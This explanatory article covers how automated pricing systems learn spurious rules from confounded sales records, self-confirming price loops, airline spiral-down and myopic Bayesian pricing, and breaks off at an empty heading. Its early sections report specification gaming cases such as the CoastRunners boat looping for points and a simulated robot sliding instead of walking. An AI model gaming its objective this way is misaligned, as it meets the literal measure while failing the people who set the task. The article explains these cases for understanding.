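# Specification gaming in automated pricing: how a learning system picks up a spurious rule from a quirk of its environment

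## What it means for a pricing system to learn the wrong rule

Automated pricing is the use of software to choose what a business charges. Passenger airlines adopted it in the 1980s, according to the textbook *Pricing and Revenue Optimization*, and it has since spread to retail, telecommunications, financial services and manufacturing. Some of this software learns from sales records instead of following rules a person wrote. It can learn a wrong rule that scores well only because of some accident in the data or environment it learned from.

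The standard example is hotel pricing. Hotels raise their rates as they fill up, so in ordinary hotel records the expensive nights are also the full ones. The economist Susan Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, imagines a hotel chain that wants to estimate how full its competitors are from the prices they post. The chain can do this from the records, because a high price is a good sign of a full hotel. But it cannot learn from the records alone how its own bookings would change if it raised every rate by 5 per cent. Chipman (2018), in *Susan Athey*, reports a talk in which Athey said that an occupancy predictor mistakenly used to set prices would recommend raising them in order to fill rooms.

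### How automated pricing works

A learning price-setter repeats a cycle. It records the prices charged and the quantities sold, and uses those records to estimate a demand curve, which is the quantity shoppers would buy at each possible price, other things being equal. Price sensitivity is how strongly that quantity falls as the price rises. For each candidate price, the system multiplies the predicted quantity by the margin over cost, and it charges the price with the highest predicted profit. It then adds the new sales to its records for the next cycle.

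Published systems follow this outline closely. *Modeling Price Elasticity for Occupancy Prediction in Hotel Dynamic Pricing* (2022) estimates price sensitivity for each room type and night, calculates occupancy at a set of prices within a reasonable range, and chooses the price with the highest expected revenue. The online fashion retailer Zalando does this on a larger scale. Its forecaster, described in *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), predicts demand for up to a million articles in 14 countries over 26 weeks, at every discount from 0 to 70 per cent in steps of five points. That makes about 5.5 billion forecasts, from which an optimiser picks the most profitable sequence of prices for each article. According to the paper, each forecast has to estimate how much people would buy if nothing changed except the price.

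This example uses invented numbers to show how the cycle goes wrong in the hotel. Suppose the hotel has 100 rooms, and on any night each extra euro on the rate loses half a booking. At a rate of p euros, demand is 100 − p/2 rooms on quiet nights and 160 − p/2 on busy nights. The manager, who knows the calendar, charges 80 euros on quiet nights and sells 60 rooms, and charges 140 euros on busy nights and sells 90. A learning system given only the rates and rooms sold fits a straight line through these two points, 20 + p/2, which implies that each extra euro gains half a booking. Predicted revenue therefore rises with the rate, so the system charges the most the hotel permits, say 160 euros. On a quiet night it sells 20 rooms and takes 3,200 euros, compared with 4,800 under the manager.

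On a busy night, though, a rate of 160 euros sells 80 rooms and brings in 12,800 euros, slightly more than the manager's 12,600. This happens to be the best possible rate for such a night, so a trial in high season would make the system look good even though it has the effect of price on demand backwards. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) makes the general point that a model that misses the causal effect of price may still lead to good decisions, and develops a statistical test for whether it has done so.

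The usual check on a predictive model, which measures how well it predicts records held back from training, would not catch the error either. The held-back nights come from the same hotel under the same manager, and the line 20 + p/2 fits them perfectly. Athey points out that where prices and quantities rise together in the data, a model with the true, downward effect of price will fit the held-back records worse than the misleading one. The true model's advantage appears only once the hotel actually changes its prices. More records of the same kind do not help. In an interview with Klotz in *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*, Athey said that firms need some sort of experimental variation in their prices.

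An easier fix in the toy hotel is to tell the learner which nights are busy, but this is harder in real hotels. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* analyses about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over about 14 months. Even with many controls for season and day of the week, the estimated effect of price on bookings was often positive or very small. The hotels also received price recommendations from a revenue-management company, whose software used local events, weather, competitors' prices and whatever information the managers passed on. Once the analysis included the recommended price as a stand-in for that information, the estimates became plausible. At the median hotel, a 3-euro price rise reduced bookings by 1 per cent.

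The method works because managers followed the recommendations closely but late. For a while, demand had already shifted but the old price still stood, so comparing bookings before and after the manager caught up isolates the effect of price. This assumes that the delays came from inattention and not from something the manager knew about demand. As a check, the researchers looked separately at days when a manager accepted a whole week of recommendations at once, and again found that higher prices reduced bookings. The wrong sign therefore appears in regressions on real hotel data, but the study does not report a hotel that set its prices by it.

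### Hand-written rules and learned rules

A shop that tells its software to stay 5 per cent below the average price of its rivals has a hand-written rule. Anyone can read it, and if it produces an absurd price, the fault lies in the instruction. Rust and Cho (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Hotel Pricing*, studied 37 months of reservations at a luxury hotel in a large American city and found that a similar rule, undercutting competitors' average price by a fixed percentage, roughly described its pricing. This was not the best policy, because charging well above its competitors was more profitable on nights when the hotel expected to sell out.

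A learned rule is a set of fitted numbers that no person wrote, like the 20 and the one-half in the toy hotel, and in a large model nobody can see at a glance what the numbers amount to. Companies also combine learned rules with hand-written ones. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zalando used to price its sales campaigns with algorithm runs, manual analysis and heuristic rules. Even Zalando's learned forecasts feed an optimiser that must respect fixed limits on stock and on the size of discount steps. An odd price in a real shop is therefore not evidence of faulty learning until someone has established which part of the system produced it.

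### Objectives, specifications and quirks

The owners of a hotel or shop want, roughly, lasting profit earned by means they find acceptable. This *intended objective* is too vague to program, so engineers give the system a measurable quantity to raise instead, such as this week's revenue, which is called the *proxy objective*. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) argue that the typical design of machine learning forces designers to make this substitution, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex.

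Zalando's proxy for sales campaigns is unusually explicit. For each article the system picks the discount d that maximises

LTP(d) + α · NMV(d).

Net merchandise value (NMV) is revenue from the campaign after returns and tax. Long-term profit (LTP) is the profit expected over the next season plus what the leftover stock might sell for afterwards, and Birr and colleagues call it a proxy for effective stock management. Staff choose the weight α. A higher α gives deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less profit later.

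The *specification* is everything that defines success for a system: its objective, its data and its training environment. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Both terms come from AI safety research. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, while Rudner and Toner use the word for the objective alone. The broad sense suits pricing better, because revenue is a sensible objective for a hotel and the problem in the example comes from the nights on which the system was trained.

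OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from outside pricing. OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time) on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

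The hotel system's bad estimate is less striking than the boat's trick, and whether it counts as specification gaming is debatable, since Krakovna's 2018 catalogue *Specification gaming examples in AI* was meant for "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". But both systems learned a *spurious rule*, which is a rule that holds in the system's data or environment for an incidental reason and fails when that reason is absent. The incidental feature that makes the rule work is a *quirk*. The boat's quirk is the placement of three targets. The hotel's is the manager's habit of raising rates when the town is busy, which leads the system to learn the spurious rule that more expensive rooms sell better. That rule fails if the hotel charges 160 euros on a wet Tuesday in November.

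In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct specification. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from specification gaming in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

### Where a quirk can sit

Quirks occur in the historical data, the behaviour of other sellers, the simulator and the measure of success. The shops in these examples are invented.

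A pricing system can learn the wrong rule from historical data. If a toy shop raises its prices every December, its records will show toys selling best when prices are high, because Christmas raises both prices and sales. Statisticians call this confounding. Records can also contain errors. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports missing weeks, inconsistent promotion labels, and price entries that differed from the prices in shops because systems updated late. A model trained on such entries could attribute a jump in sales to a price that shoppers never saw. PepsiCo added automatic checks for implausible combinations of price and volume. These should catch the larger errors but would miss the toy shop's confounding, because its December records are plausible.

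Other sellers' behavior is a less visible source of wrong rules. A shop's software may learn that it can raise the price of a kettle without losing sales, when this works only because a rival's software copies every increase within the hour. The rule will fail when the rival switches software. Rust and Cho found that prices at the luxury hotel they studied moved closely with its competitors' prices. Records from such a hotel probably include few nights when it changed its prices and its competitors didn't, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if it did so.

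A manufacturer that sells through independent shops sets a list price, but the shopkeepers decide what customers pay. Cadahia Delgado (2026) points out in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* that a price sensitivity estimated from list prices therefore reflects both how shoppers respond to prices and how shopkeepers pass on list-price changes. If shopkeepers start passing on changes differently, the estimate becomes wrong even if shoppers behave as before.

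The simulator is the third place where pricing software can learn a wrong rule. Developers can train or test the software in an artificial market, where mistakes cost nothing. If the simulated shoppers don't remember last week's price, the software can learn to alternate steep rises with "sales" that real shoppers would soon recognize as false discounts. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the problem more to a false assumption about the world than to the simulator bug itself, and designers can make false assumptions about real environments too.

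Cadahia Delgado's results show how much the assessment of a pricing system can depend on who wrote the simulator. The study tested a system that can decline to recommend a price change when the evidence looks weak, using synthetic markets where the true effect of price was known. In one market, the system declined on 52 per cent of the products whose price effect was identifiable by construction. In a market written independently, it declined on 87 per cent. The probability of a harmful price change fell to 0.2 per cent in the first market and 3.6 per cent in the second, where much of the improvement came from acting rarely.

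Finally, a pricing system can learn the wrong rule because its measure of success is incomplete. A supermarket that scores its software on this week's revenue will count half-price washing powder as a success, because the measure leaves out the slow weeks that follow, while households use up their stock. Zalando's older campaign pricing used an even weaker proxy. It aimed for target average discounts and took revenue and profit into account only implicitly. The newer system, with both in its objective, earned about 6 per cent more profit across 23 randomised comparisons in 12 markets, at similar sales and revenue. It also brought a daily forecaster and much faster decisions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the better objective alone. The new objective still lacks a separate term for customer acquisition or retention, which Birr and colleagues address only indirectly, through campaign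 revenue.

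## Sales records: when past prices mislead the learner

Sales records reflect both how shoppers responded to prices and how the manager chose those prices. A learning system that treats the records as evidence of shoppers' responses alone can recommend the wrong price even when every entry is correct.

### The busy-day shop

A hypothetical shop sells one product at either $10 or $12. Of 100 days, 50 are quiet and 50 are busy. On a quiet day it sells 60 units at $10 or 40 at $12, and on a busy day 120 at $10 or 100 at $12, so the higher price always reduces sales by 20 units a day. The manager can tell in advance which days will be busy, and charges $12 on 40 of the busy days but only 10 of the quiet ones.

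| | Days at $10 | Units sold per day | Days at $12 | Units sold per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Busy | 10 | 120 | 40 | 100 |
| All days | 50 | 72 (average) | 50 | 88 (average) |

Busy and quiet days are equally common, so the shop would sell an average of 90 units a day if it always charged $10 and 70 if it always charged $12. That is $900 a day against $840, so $10 earns about 7 per cent more. But a system given only the prices and sales calculates average revenue of $1,056 on the days priced at $12 and $720 on the days priced at $10, so $12 seems to earn 47 per cent more. If the system charged $12 every day, average revenue would fall from the manager's $888 a day to $840.

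The analyst can correct the error by comparing the two prices separately on quiet days and busy days. On quiet days $10 brings in $600 and $12 brings in $480, while on busy days both bring in $1,200. Quiet and busy days are equally common, so the analyst gives them equal weight and gets the correct averages of 90 sales a day at $10 and 70 at $12. The misleading average of 88 at $12 came from a sample in which 80 per cent of the days were busy.

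As with the toy hotel, more records of the same kind would not help. After 10,000 days under the same manager, the averages would still be 88 and 72. In a real shop, extra data would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

The size of the mistake has an exact expression. Let P be the price the manager charged on a given day, Y the number of units sold, and Y(p) the number the shop would have sold that day at price p. A predictive model estimates E[Y | P = p], the average sales on days when the price happened to be p. Someone choosing a price needs E[Y(p)], the average over all days if the shop charged p on every one of them. Let ε be the amount by which a day's demand is above or below the average demand at the same price. On days when the price was p, sales equal E[Y(p)] + ε, and averaging over those days gives

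E[Y | P = p] − E[Y(p)] = E[ε | P = p].

In the shop, ε is +30 on busy days and −30 on quiet days. The gap at $12 is therefore 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 units, the difference between 88 and 70, and the gap at $10 is −18 units. If the manager had chosen prices by tossing a coin, ε would be unrelated to price and the gap would be zero, which is the argument for randomised price tests.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Nathan Kallus derive this gap in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* and call it the confounding error. They distinguish it from the ordinary errors of a regression, which average zero at every price by construction, however severe the confounding. An analyst who inspects the ordinary errors will therefore find nothing wrong.

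### Two models that fit the same records

Bertsimas and Kallus illustrate the problem with a hypothetical campus shop that sells a hoodie for $20 or $28 and pays $19 for it. The shop has charged each price on half the days. It sold an average of 10/9 hoodies a day at $20 and 1/9 at $28. Alice, an analyst, takes these averages as the demand at each price. That gives a profit of $1.11 a day at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20.

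Her colleague Bob builds another model that implies exactly the same table of past prices and sales. In his model, average demand is 16/15 at $20 and 5/33 at $28. Profit is $1.07 a day at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28.

Both models can fit the sales records because the shop charges only one price a day, and nobody observes what it would have sold that day at the other price. Alice and Bob make different assumptions about those unobserved sales, and choosing between them requires knowing how the shop set its prices. Suppose there is a home game on two days a month, and more people want hoodies on those days. Alice is right if the shop ignored the games when it set its prices, but Bob is right if it cut the price to $20 on five game days out of six, because the $28 days then include too few games and their average understates what the shop could sell at $28. This bias is the opposite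 of the one at the busy-day shop, where high prices coincided with strong demand.

A more flexible model would not solve the problem. The records fit a straight line that meets the usual conditions for a regression, with errors that average zero and have the same spread at both prices. Bertsimas and Kallus use the example to prove that, even under those conditions, prices and sales alone do not determine the best price.

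### When prediction is good enough

Predictive pricing may still be useful, and the best support for this is a set of guarantees that Bertsimas and Kallus prove. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so a moderately wrong price may reduce profit only slightly.

The guarantees assume that true average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let the size of the market be the average demand when the price is barely above cost, and let γ be the largest confounding error as a fraction of that size. The price chosen by prediction then earns at least

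1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible profit. With a confounding error of 1 per cent, that is 96 per cent of the best profit. With an error of 5 per cent it is 75 per cent, and above about 17 per cent the formula guarantees nothing.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the records understate sales below some price and overstate them above it. If the records overstated sales by the same 5 per cent of the market at every price, the loss would be only 0.25 per cent of profit, according to the proof. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, the study of nine European hotels, gives a rough idea of the losses in practice. If each of an average hotel's 2,000 active rates were wrong by 7 euros, the hotel would lose about 40 euros a day in total.

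The guarantee improves if the shop tends to cut prices when demand is strong, for example because it advertises its discounts. An error of 5 per cent then leaves at least 84 per cent of the best profit. If price and ε also follow a joint normal distribution, the guarantee no longer depends on the size of the error, and the predictive price earns at least 1 − (average sales ÷ market size)² of the best profit. This is about 94 per cent when average sales are a quarter of the market size.

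A business cannot work out γ from its sales records, so it needs outside knowledge to tell whether γ is small. The better guarantees also do not apply to hotels and shops that raise prices when demand is strong. In the busy-day shop, the market would be 190 units if the true demand line continued down to a price of zero, and a gap of 18 units is 9.5 per cent of that. If the gap were no larger at any other price, the basic formula would guarantee about half of the best revenue, ignoring costs. The actual loss from choosing $12 over $10 is about 7 per cent.

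When demand doesn't follow a straight line, the predictive method can lose all the available profit. In Bertsimas and Kallus's simulated market, the best price is 2.50, which earns a profit of 31.25. An unrecorded factor influences both price and demand, and even with unlimited data the predictive method chooses a price of 4.33 and earns exactly zero.

They then examined real records from an online car-loan company, which show the interest rate it quoted each applicant and whether the applicant accepted. The company had based its rates on credit information and other criteria, which probably also affected how willing people were to accept. Bertsimas and Kallus divided applicants into 16 groups by credit score, loan length and time period, and chose one rate for each group in three ways:

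- a flexible curve relating acceptance to the rate;
- a logistic regression, which fits a standard S-shaped curve;
- a logistic regression that also allowed for differences between applicants, such as credit score, loan amount and whether the car was new.

The adjusted regression first estimates how likely the company was to quote each applicant the rate it did. It then uses this likelihood as an extra input when predicting acceptance, and averages the predictions over everyone in the group. A statistical test checks whether the profit from a chosen rate falls short of the best by more than chance would explain. Profit fell short in 13 of the 16 groups with the flexible curve's rates, in 9 with the plain logistic regression's and in 2 with the adjusted regression's. On average, the adjusted method recovered 70 per cent of the profit lost by the flexible curve and 36 per cent of that lost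 by the plain regression.

These profits are estimates, since no lender charged the new rates. The adjustment and the test also assume that the chosen applicant details include everything that influenced both the rate and the decision to accept. Bertsimas and Kallus left out competitors' rates, which were in the data set and could plausibly have influenced both.

### Controls and double machine learning

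Separating busy from quiet days is a simple case of controlling for a common cause. *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Miao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for doing this in pricing. Nothing unrecorded may have influenced both the price and the revenue, and the business must have quoted similar customers a range of prices. The busy-day shop meets the second condition because the manager sometimes charged $10 on busy days. The toy hotel in the previous section fails it because its manager charged a single rate on each kind of night, so labelling the busy nights would not have been enough without some nights at other rates.

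Recording more about customers does not help if the important cause is still missing. In a constructed example from Miao and colleagues, a firm knows each customer's type but does not record a second factor that affects demand. It charges 3 when that factor makes demand strong and 1 when it makes it weak. For both types of customer, the higher price appears to bring in more revenue. Charging everyone 3 earns 4.5 on average, while the best prices, 2 for one type and 2.5 for the other, earn 5.125.

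Double machine learning extends the same adjustment to cases with hundreds of possible common causes. One model predicts price and another predicts sales, both from the recorded conditions. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual figure and compares the differences. On busy days in the shop, the average price is $11.60 and average sales are 104 units. A busy day at $10 is therefore $1.60 below the predicted price and sells 16 more units than predicted. A busy day at $12 is 40 cents above the predicted price and sells 4 fewer. On both busy and quiet days, each extra dollar reduces sales by 10 units, which is the true effect.

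A single model with many inputs usually shrinks its estimates to avoid fitting noise, and this can distort the effect of price. Kumar, Boluki and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation*, tested a two-stage method for airline pricing. In simulations it reduced the error in estimated price sensitivity from 25 to 4 per cent. But this version of the method still relies on the records to include the common causes, and neither stage could allow for busy days if nobody had recorded them.

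### Cost changes and other instruments

When an important cause is missing from the records, economists look for an *instrument*, something that changes the price but has no other connection with demand. The usual example is a change in cost. If a supplier charges more and the shop passes this on, the shop has raised its price for a reason unrelated to how many customers it expects. Any fall in sales is then probably due to the higher price.

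Biswas, Yoganarasimhan and Zhang (2026), in *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?*, apply this to a Brazilian pet-supplies chain with more than 200 shops. They first predict each brand's price from its wholesale cost, the shop and the month. The unexplained part of the price may reflect what a manager knew about local demand, so they add it to their demand model as a separate input. They can then estimate the effect of price from the changes driven by cost. Among customers who had bought only in the shops, a higher unexplained part of the price of cat litter went with higher demand, as in the busy-day shop. For dog food, cat food and dog hygiene mats, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

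The method assumes that wholesale costs affect what people buy only through the shelf price, and that these costs are unrelated to other changes in demand. The retailer says that its contracts with manufacturers determine these costs, which change less often than shelf prices. This makes the assumption more believable, but it would fail if a manufacturer cut its wholesale price during an advertising campaign, because both the lower shelf price and the advertising would raise sales.

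How an analyst uses cost data can also change the estimates. Yang and Kimoto (2026), in *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables*, studied demand for cereal in supermarket records. One set of their estimates used retail prices predicted from promotions and the shop's cost of buying its stock, and the other used that cost directly. The two sets differed significantly for four of the five machine-learning methods they tried.

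Hotels rarely have useful cost changes, because the cost of a room does not change from day to day. Another common instrument is the price of similar products in other places, which is assumed to reflect the same costs but not the same local demand. The European hotel study tried this with prices at the other hotels in its sample, but most of the estimates still implied that higher prices increased bookings. Weather is one likely reason, since a sunny forecast can fill hotels in several places at once. For one of the largest hotels, the researchers then left out the last 15 days before arrival, when forecasts are most reliable, but they found the expected negative effect only after they added the recommended prices to the analysis.

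In lending, the most obvious candidates for an instrument are the tools a company uses to set its prices. An advertised interest rate changes the total cost of a loan, but applicants may also react to the rate itself, so it is not a valid instrument. Miao and colleagues developed a method that allows for such direct effects, but it assumes instead that the unrecorded factors that make some customers more sensitive to price are separate from the ones the company used to set past prices. Whether this is true depends on how the company works.

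### Managers who respond late

The hotel study's main method uses the recommended price as a stand-in for what the manager knew. This works only if the recommendation captures all the relevant information and any remaining difference between the recommended and actual price is unrelated to demand.

The managers' working habits support the second assumption. Keeping two months of prices up to date at the median hotel means changing about 300 rates by hand. At one of the two largest hotels, the manager made about half of all price changes on Tuesdays and Saturdays and very few on Thursdays and Sundays, while the recommendations changed much more evenly through the week. Such delays in updating prices seem to come from a busy schedule more than from private knowledge about guests.

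The study's separate check on whole weeks of accepted recommendations draws on 52 per cent of all the managers' price updates. It also depends on the recommendations. When the researchers included whole-week changes that did not match them, the estimated effect of price turned positive. Many simultaneous price changes are therefore not enough to estimate the effect of price reliably, because some of them reflect what the manager knows about demand.

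The same method would fail if a loan officer overrode a computer's recommendation after learning something about the applicant, because the difference between the recommendation and the decision would contain the information that the analyst needs to remove.

### Models that learn the manager's pricing policy

A retail chain may have thousands of shops, each of which has tried only two or three prices. Pooling the records can help to estimate demand at one shop using data from another. But Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, show that a pooled model can learn how managers set prices instead of how shoppers respond to them.

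Suppose every shop loses one sale for each dollar added to the price, but some shops have more customers. A shop with demand of 10 − p earns the most revenue at $5, where it sells 5 units. A shop with demand of 12 − p does best at $6, where it sells 6. If every manager charges the best price, the pooled records show one more sale for each extra dollar, when the true effect is one fewer. The more accurately managers set prices, the more misleading the records become, because pricing errors leave some evidence of the true effect.

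Meta-learning, a more elaborate approach, gives the model some of a shop's prices and sales and trains it to predict sales at another price. This also fails, because the other price is a clue to how strong demand is at that shop. Adding that price to the model's inputs creates a worse problem. If p is the price, the lines 10 − p and p both predict 5 sales at $5, so both satisfy the training objective perfectly. But they slope in opposite directions, and only one is useful for setting a price.

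Gupta and Kamble solve this by giving the model all of a shop's prices but hiding the sales at two of them. They then score the model's line at one of those two prices, chosen at random. A line that is right at only one price no longer gets a good score on average, so the model has to learn the slope as well.

They tested this in simulated shops where prices closely followed demand and each shop had tried two prices. Their method's mean squared error in estimating the level of demand was 0.65, compared with 2.0 for ordinary meta-learning and 25.8 for simple pooling. The version that added the other price to the inputs had an error of about 96. When prices followed demand only loosely, ordinary meta-learning had a lower error than their method, 0.43 compared with 0.95, because their method loses information by hiding sales figures.

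Gupta and Kamble also tested their method on records from a British online gift retailer. The true effect of price is unknown there, so they could check only the predictions. Their method predicted sales best in both tests, though in one its lead was less than 1 per cent. In the other, only 39 per cent of its estimated slopes were negative in a typical run, so for most products the model predicted that higher prices would increase sales. Ordinary meta-learning made the worst predictions in that test but had the most plausible slopes, with 80 per cent of them negative. Gupta and Kamble do not treat any of these slopes as real price effects, because most of the price episodes in the training data lasted a single day.

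The repair assumes that demand follows a straight line and that each shop has charged at least two different prices that were not set in response to passing changes in demand. Nobody can confirm from the sales records alone that both assumptions hold. The second fails in the busy-day shop, where the manager sets each day's price according to that day's demand. The model also learns how past prices relate to a shop's demand, so it may need retraining if managers start setting prices differently.

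### Sales missing from the records

All of these methods treat recorded sales as a measure of demand, but sales can understate demand when a product runs out. Suppose the busy-day shop stocks only 100 units each morning. On busy days it sells 100 units at either $10 or $12, although customers wanted 120 at $10. Separating busy from quiet days no longer corrects the estimate, because price seems to have no effect on busy-day sales. A system that extends this pattern to $14 predicts 100 sales and revenue of $1,400. If demand keeps falling by 10 units per dollar, the shop actually sells 80 units and takes $1,120, less than the $1,200 it would take at $12.

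The system learns the spurious rule that busy shoppers do not care about price because the size of the morning delivery limits how much the shop can sell. One remedy is to record when the product ran out and treat that day's sales as a minimum estimate of demand. This requires accurate stock records and an assumption about how much more the shop could have sold.

Records can also leave out people who decided not to buy. Gupta and Kamble warn that their gift-retailer data omit days without sales. If a product sells one unit on each of two days out of ten at a high price, its true average is 0.2 units a day, but the records contain only those two days and give an average of 1. Kumar and colleagues say that missing information about lost sales makes automated pricing difficult in many industries. An airline that records only ticket sales, for example, has no data on the travellers who saw the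 fare and left.

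## Mathematical analysis: how a pricing system hides or seeks out its own errors

A pricing system learns from sales records produced by the prices it has charged. This can go wrong in two ways, even for a seller with no rivals and no confounding in its data. The system can settle at a price where a wrong model happens to predict sales correctly, so new records never reveal the error. It can also choose a price because the model overestimates what that price will earn. Most of the evidence for both problems is theoretical and comes from proofs and simulations.

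### A wrong price that confirms itself

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a week at a price of p dollars, so each extra dollar loses one sale. The product costs nothing to supply. Weekly revenue is p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of $5, where it equals $25.

The shop's software wrongly assumes that each $1 price increase loses only half a sale. Its model of demand is a − 0.5p, and every week it re-estimates a from that week's sales. If the shop starts at $5 and sells 5 units, the software calculates that a is 7.5. Revenue in the model is then p(7.5 − 0.5p), which is highest at $7.50, so the software sets that as the next price.

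| Week | Price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | – | 5.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | $7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | $18.75 |
| 3 | $6.25 | 3.13 | 3.75 | $23.44 |
| 4 | $6.88 | 3.44 | 3.13 | $21.48 |
| Eventually | $6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | $22.22 |

After a week at price p, the new estimate of a is (10 − p) + 0.5p, or 10 − 0.5p. With an assumed slope of one half, the price that looks best equals a, so the next price is also 10 − 0.5p. Each step halves the distance to $6.67, where the price stops changing.

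At $6.67 the forecast is exactly right, but the shop earns 11 per cent less than it could. Further weeks at that price only confirm the forecast. The model also makes the best price, $5, look worse than $6.67, because it predicts revenue of $20.83 at $5 when the shop would take $25.

Other wrong slopes have the same effect. If the software assumes that each dollar loses b sales, the self-confirming price is 10/(1 + b) and revenue there is 100b/(1 + b)². Assuming a slope of 2, twice the true figure, leads to a price of $3.33 and the same revenue of $22.22 as assuming half the true figure. When b is one third or less, the price keeps swinging up and down instead of settling, and the shop would at least notice the large forecast errors.

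The data from the first two weeks were enough to correct the model. Sales fell by 2.5 units when the price rose by $2.50, which gives the true slope of one. The software could not use these data to correct the slope because its programmers had fixed it in advance.

### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

The error costs the toy shop a fixed 11 per cent, but in airline booking, repeated updating can make the losses grow. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how wrong assumptions about customers can steadily reduce an airline's full-fare sales and revenue.

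An airline often sells similar seats at a discount fare and a full fare. The number of seats it holds back for full-fare passengers is called the protection level. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, the airline holds back another seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is greater than the discount fare divided by the full fare. If the discount fare is 0.7 and the full fare is 1, the airline holds back a seat when it has more than a 70 per cent chance of selling it at full fare.

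The rule assumes that each passenger wants only one kind of ticket. In practice, some people would pay the full fare if they had to, but take a discount ticket when they can get one. The spiral then develops as follows:

1. The airline forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales and sets the protection level.
2. Flexible passengers buy discount tickets while these are available, which reduces full-fare sales.
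3. The airline treats the lower sales as lower demand for full-fare tickets.
4. It holds back fewer seats on the next flight, so more flexible passengers find discount tickets and full-fare sales fall again.

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) describes an extreme case in which an airline ends up selling every seat at the lowest fare, although every customer would have paid the highest.

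A conference paper with the same title as the 2006 article, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives a numerical example. A flight has 100 seats, with fares of 0.7 and 1. On average, 50 people who will pay only the discount fare arrive first, followed by 50 flexible passengers and then 50 who want only full-fare tickets. The manager's model leaves out the flexible group and puts 75 people in each of the other two. The best protection level is 95, but the model gives 70.

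Using the wrong model once does limited damage. At a protection level of 70, the airline sells 30 discount tickets and 70 full-fare tickets on almost every flight and earns about 91, compared with about 96 at the best level. But it never records more than 70 full-fare sales on these flights, even though about 100 people would have paid the full fare. A typical updating method lowers the protection level slightly whenever full-fare sales don't exceed it, so here it lowers the level after almost every flight.

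Kleywegt and colleagues simulated this process ten times, starting with all 100 seats protected. The protection level fell to zero, the worst possible value. Revenue at that level is only about 71, so the airline would have done much better by keeping its original wrong forecast and ignoring the new data.

Airlines often adjust their records for sales lost when a flight is full, but this does not remove the cause of the spiral. Even if the airline counted everyone who asked for a full-fare ticket after the flight sold out, it would still not count the flexible passengers who had already bought discount tickets. The number of these passengers depends on the protection level, which the forecast leaves out.

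Eijken simulated a version of the booking rule that allows for passengers switching between fares, which reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. Eijken also warns that preventing the spiral should not be the main aim, since a method can prevent it and still earn poor revenue. For example, an airline that never changed its protection level would avoid the spiral but might hold back the wrong number of seats.

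### Why charging the best-looking price can stop learning

A seller can also get stuck without making any wrong assumption about demand. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who offers a product to one customer at a time. The seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, but not which. The best price is 0.78 under the first, steeper curve and 1.33 under the second, flatter one.

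The seller starts with a probability for each curve and charges whatever price has the highest expected revenue. After each sale or refusal, the seller updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This policy is called myopic because it considers only the next customer.

At a price of 1, both curves give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so the customer's decision is no evidence for either. When the seller is 67 per cent sure that the flatter curve is correct, 1 is also the price with the highest expected revenue. The seller therefore charges 1, learns nothing about which curve is correct, and charges every later customer the same price.

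Starting from a different probability does not avoid the trap. As the seller's probability approaches 67 per cent, the price approaches 1 and each response becomes less informative. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, the probability can never cross 67 per cent. If a seller starts at 50 per cent and the flatter curve is true, the price always ends up at 1. If the steeper curve is true, their formula gives a 50 per cent chance of the same outcome.

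A seller stuck at a price of 1 loses about 6 per cent of revenue if the flatter curve is true and 8 per cent if the steeper one is. In simulations where each curve was true half the time, the total loss after 500 customers equalled the ideal revenue from about 27 of them and kept growing at a steady rate.

Some demand curves do not have this problem. In one example, two S-shaped curves cross at 0.95, but the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's probability changes. The seller therefore never charges the uninformative price and quickly identifies the true curve. But Harrison and colleagues experimented with several types of demand curve and usually found a trap.

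Two remedies were tested. The first keeps prices at least a set distance from 1. With a distance of 0.2, the total loss levels off at the revenue from about seven customers, however long the seller continues. The second charges a test price whenever the seller's probability is close to 67 per cent. The best version lost the revenue from about four customers over 2,000 sales. With a test price of 1, the same method lost the revenue from as many as 144 customers.

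### How much exploration is enough

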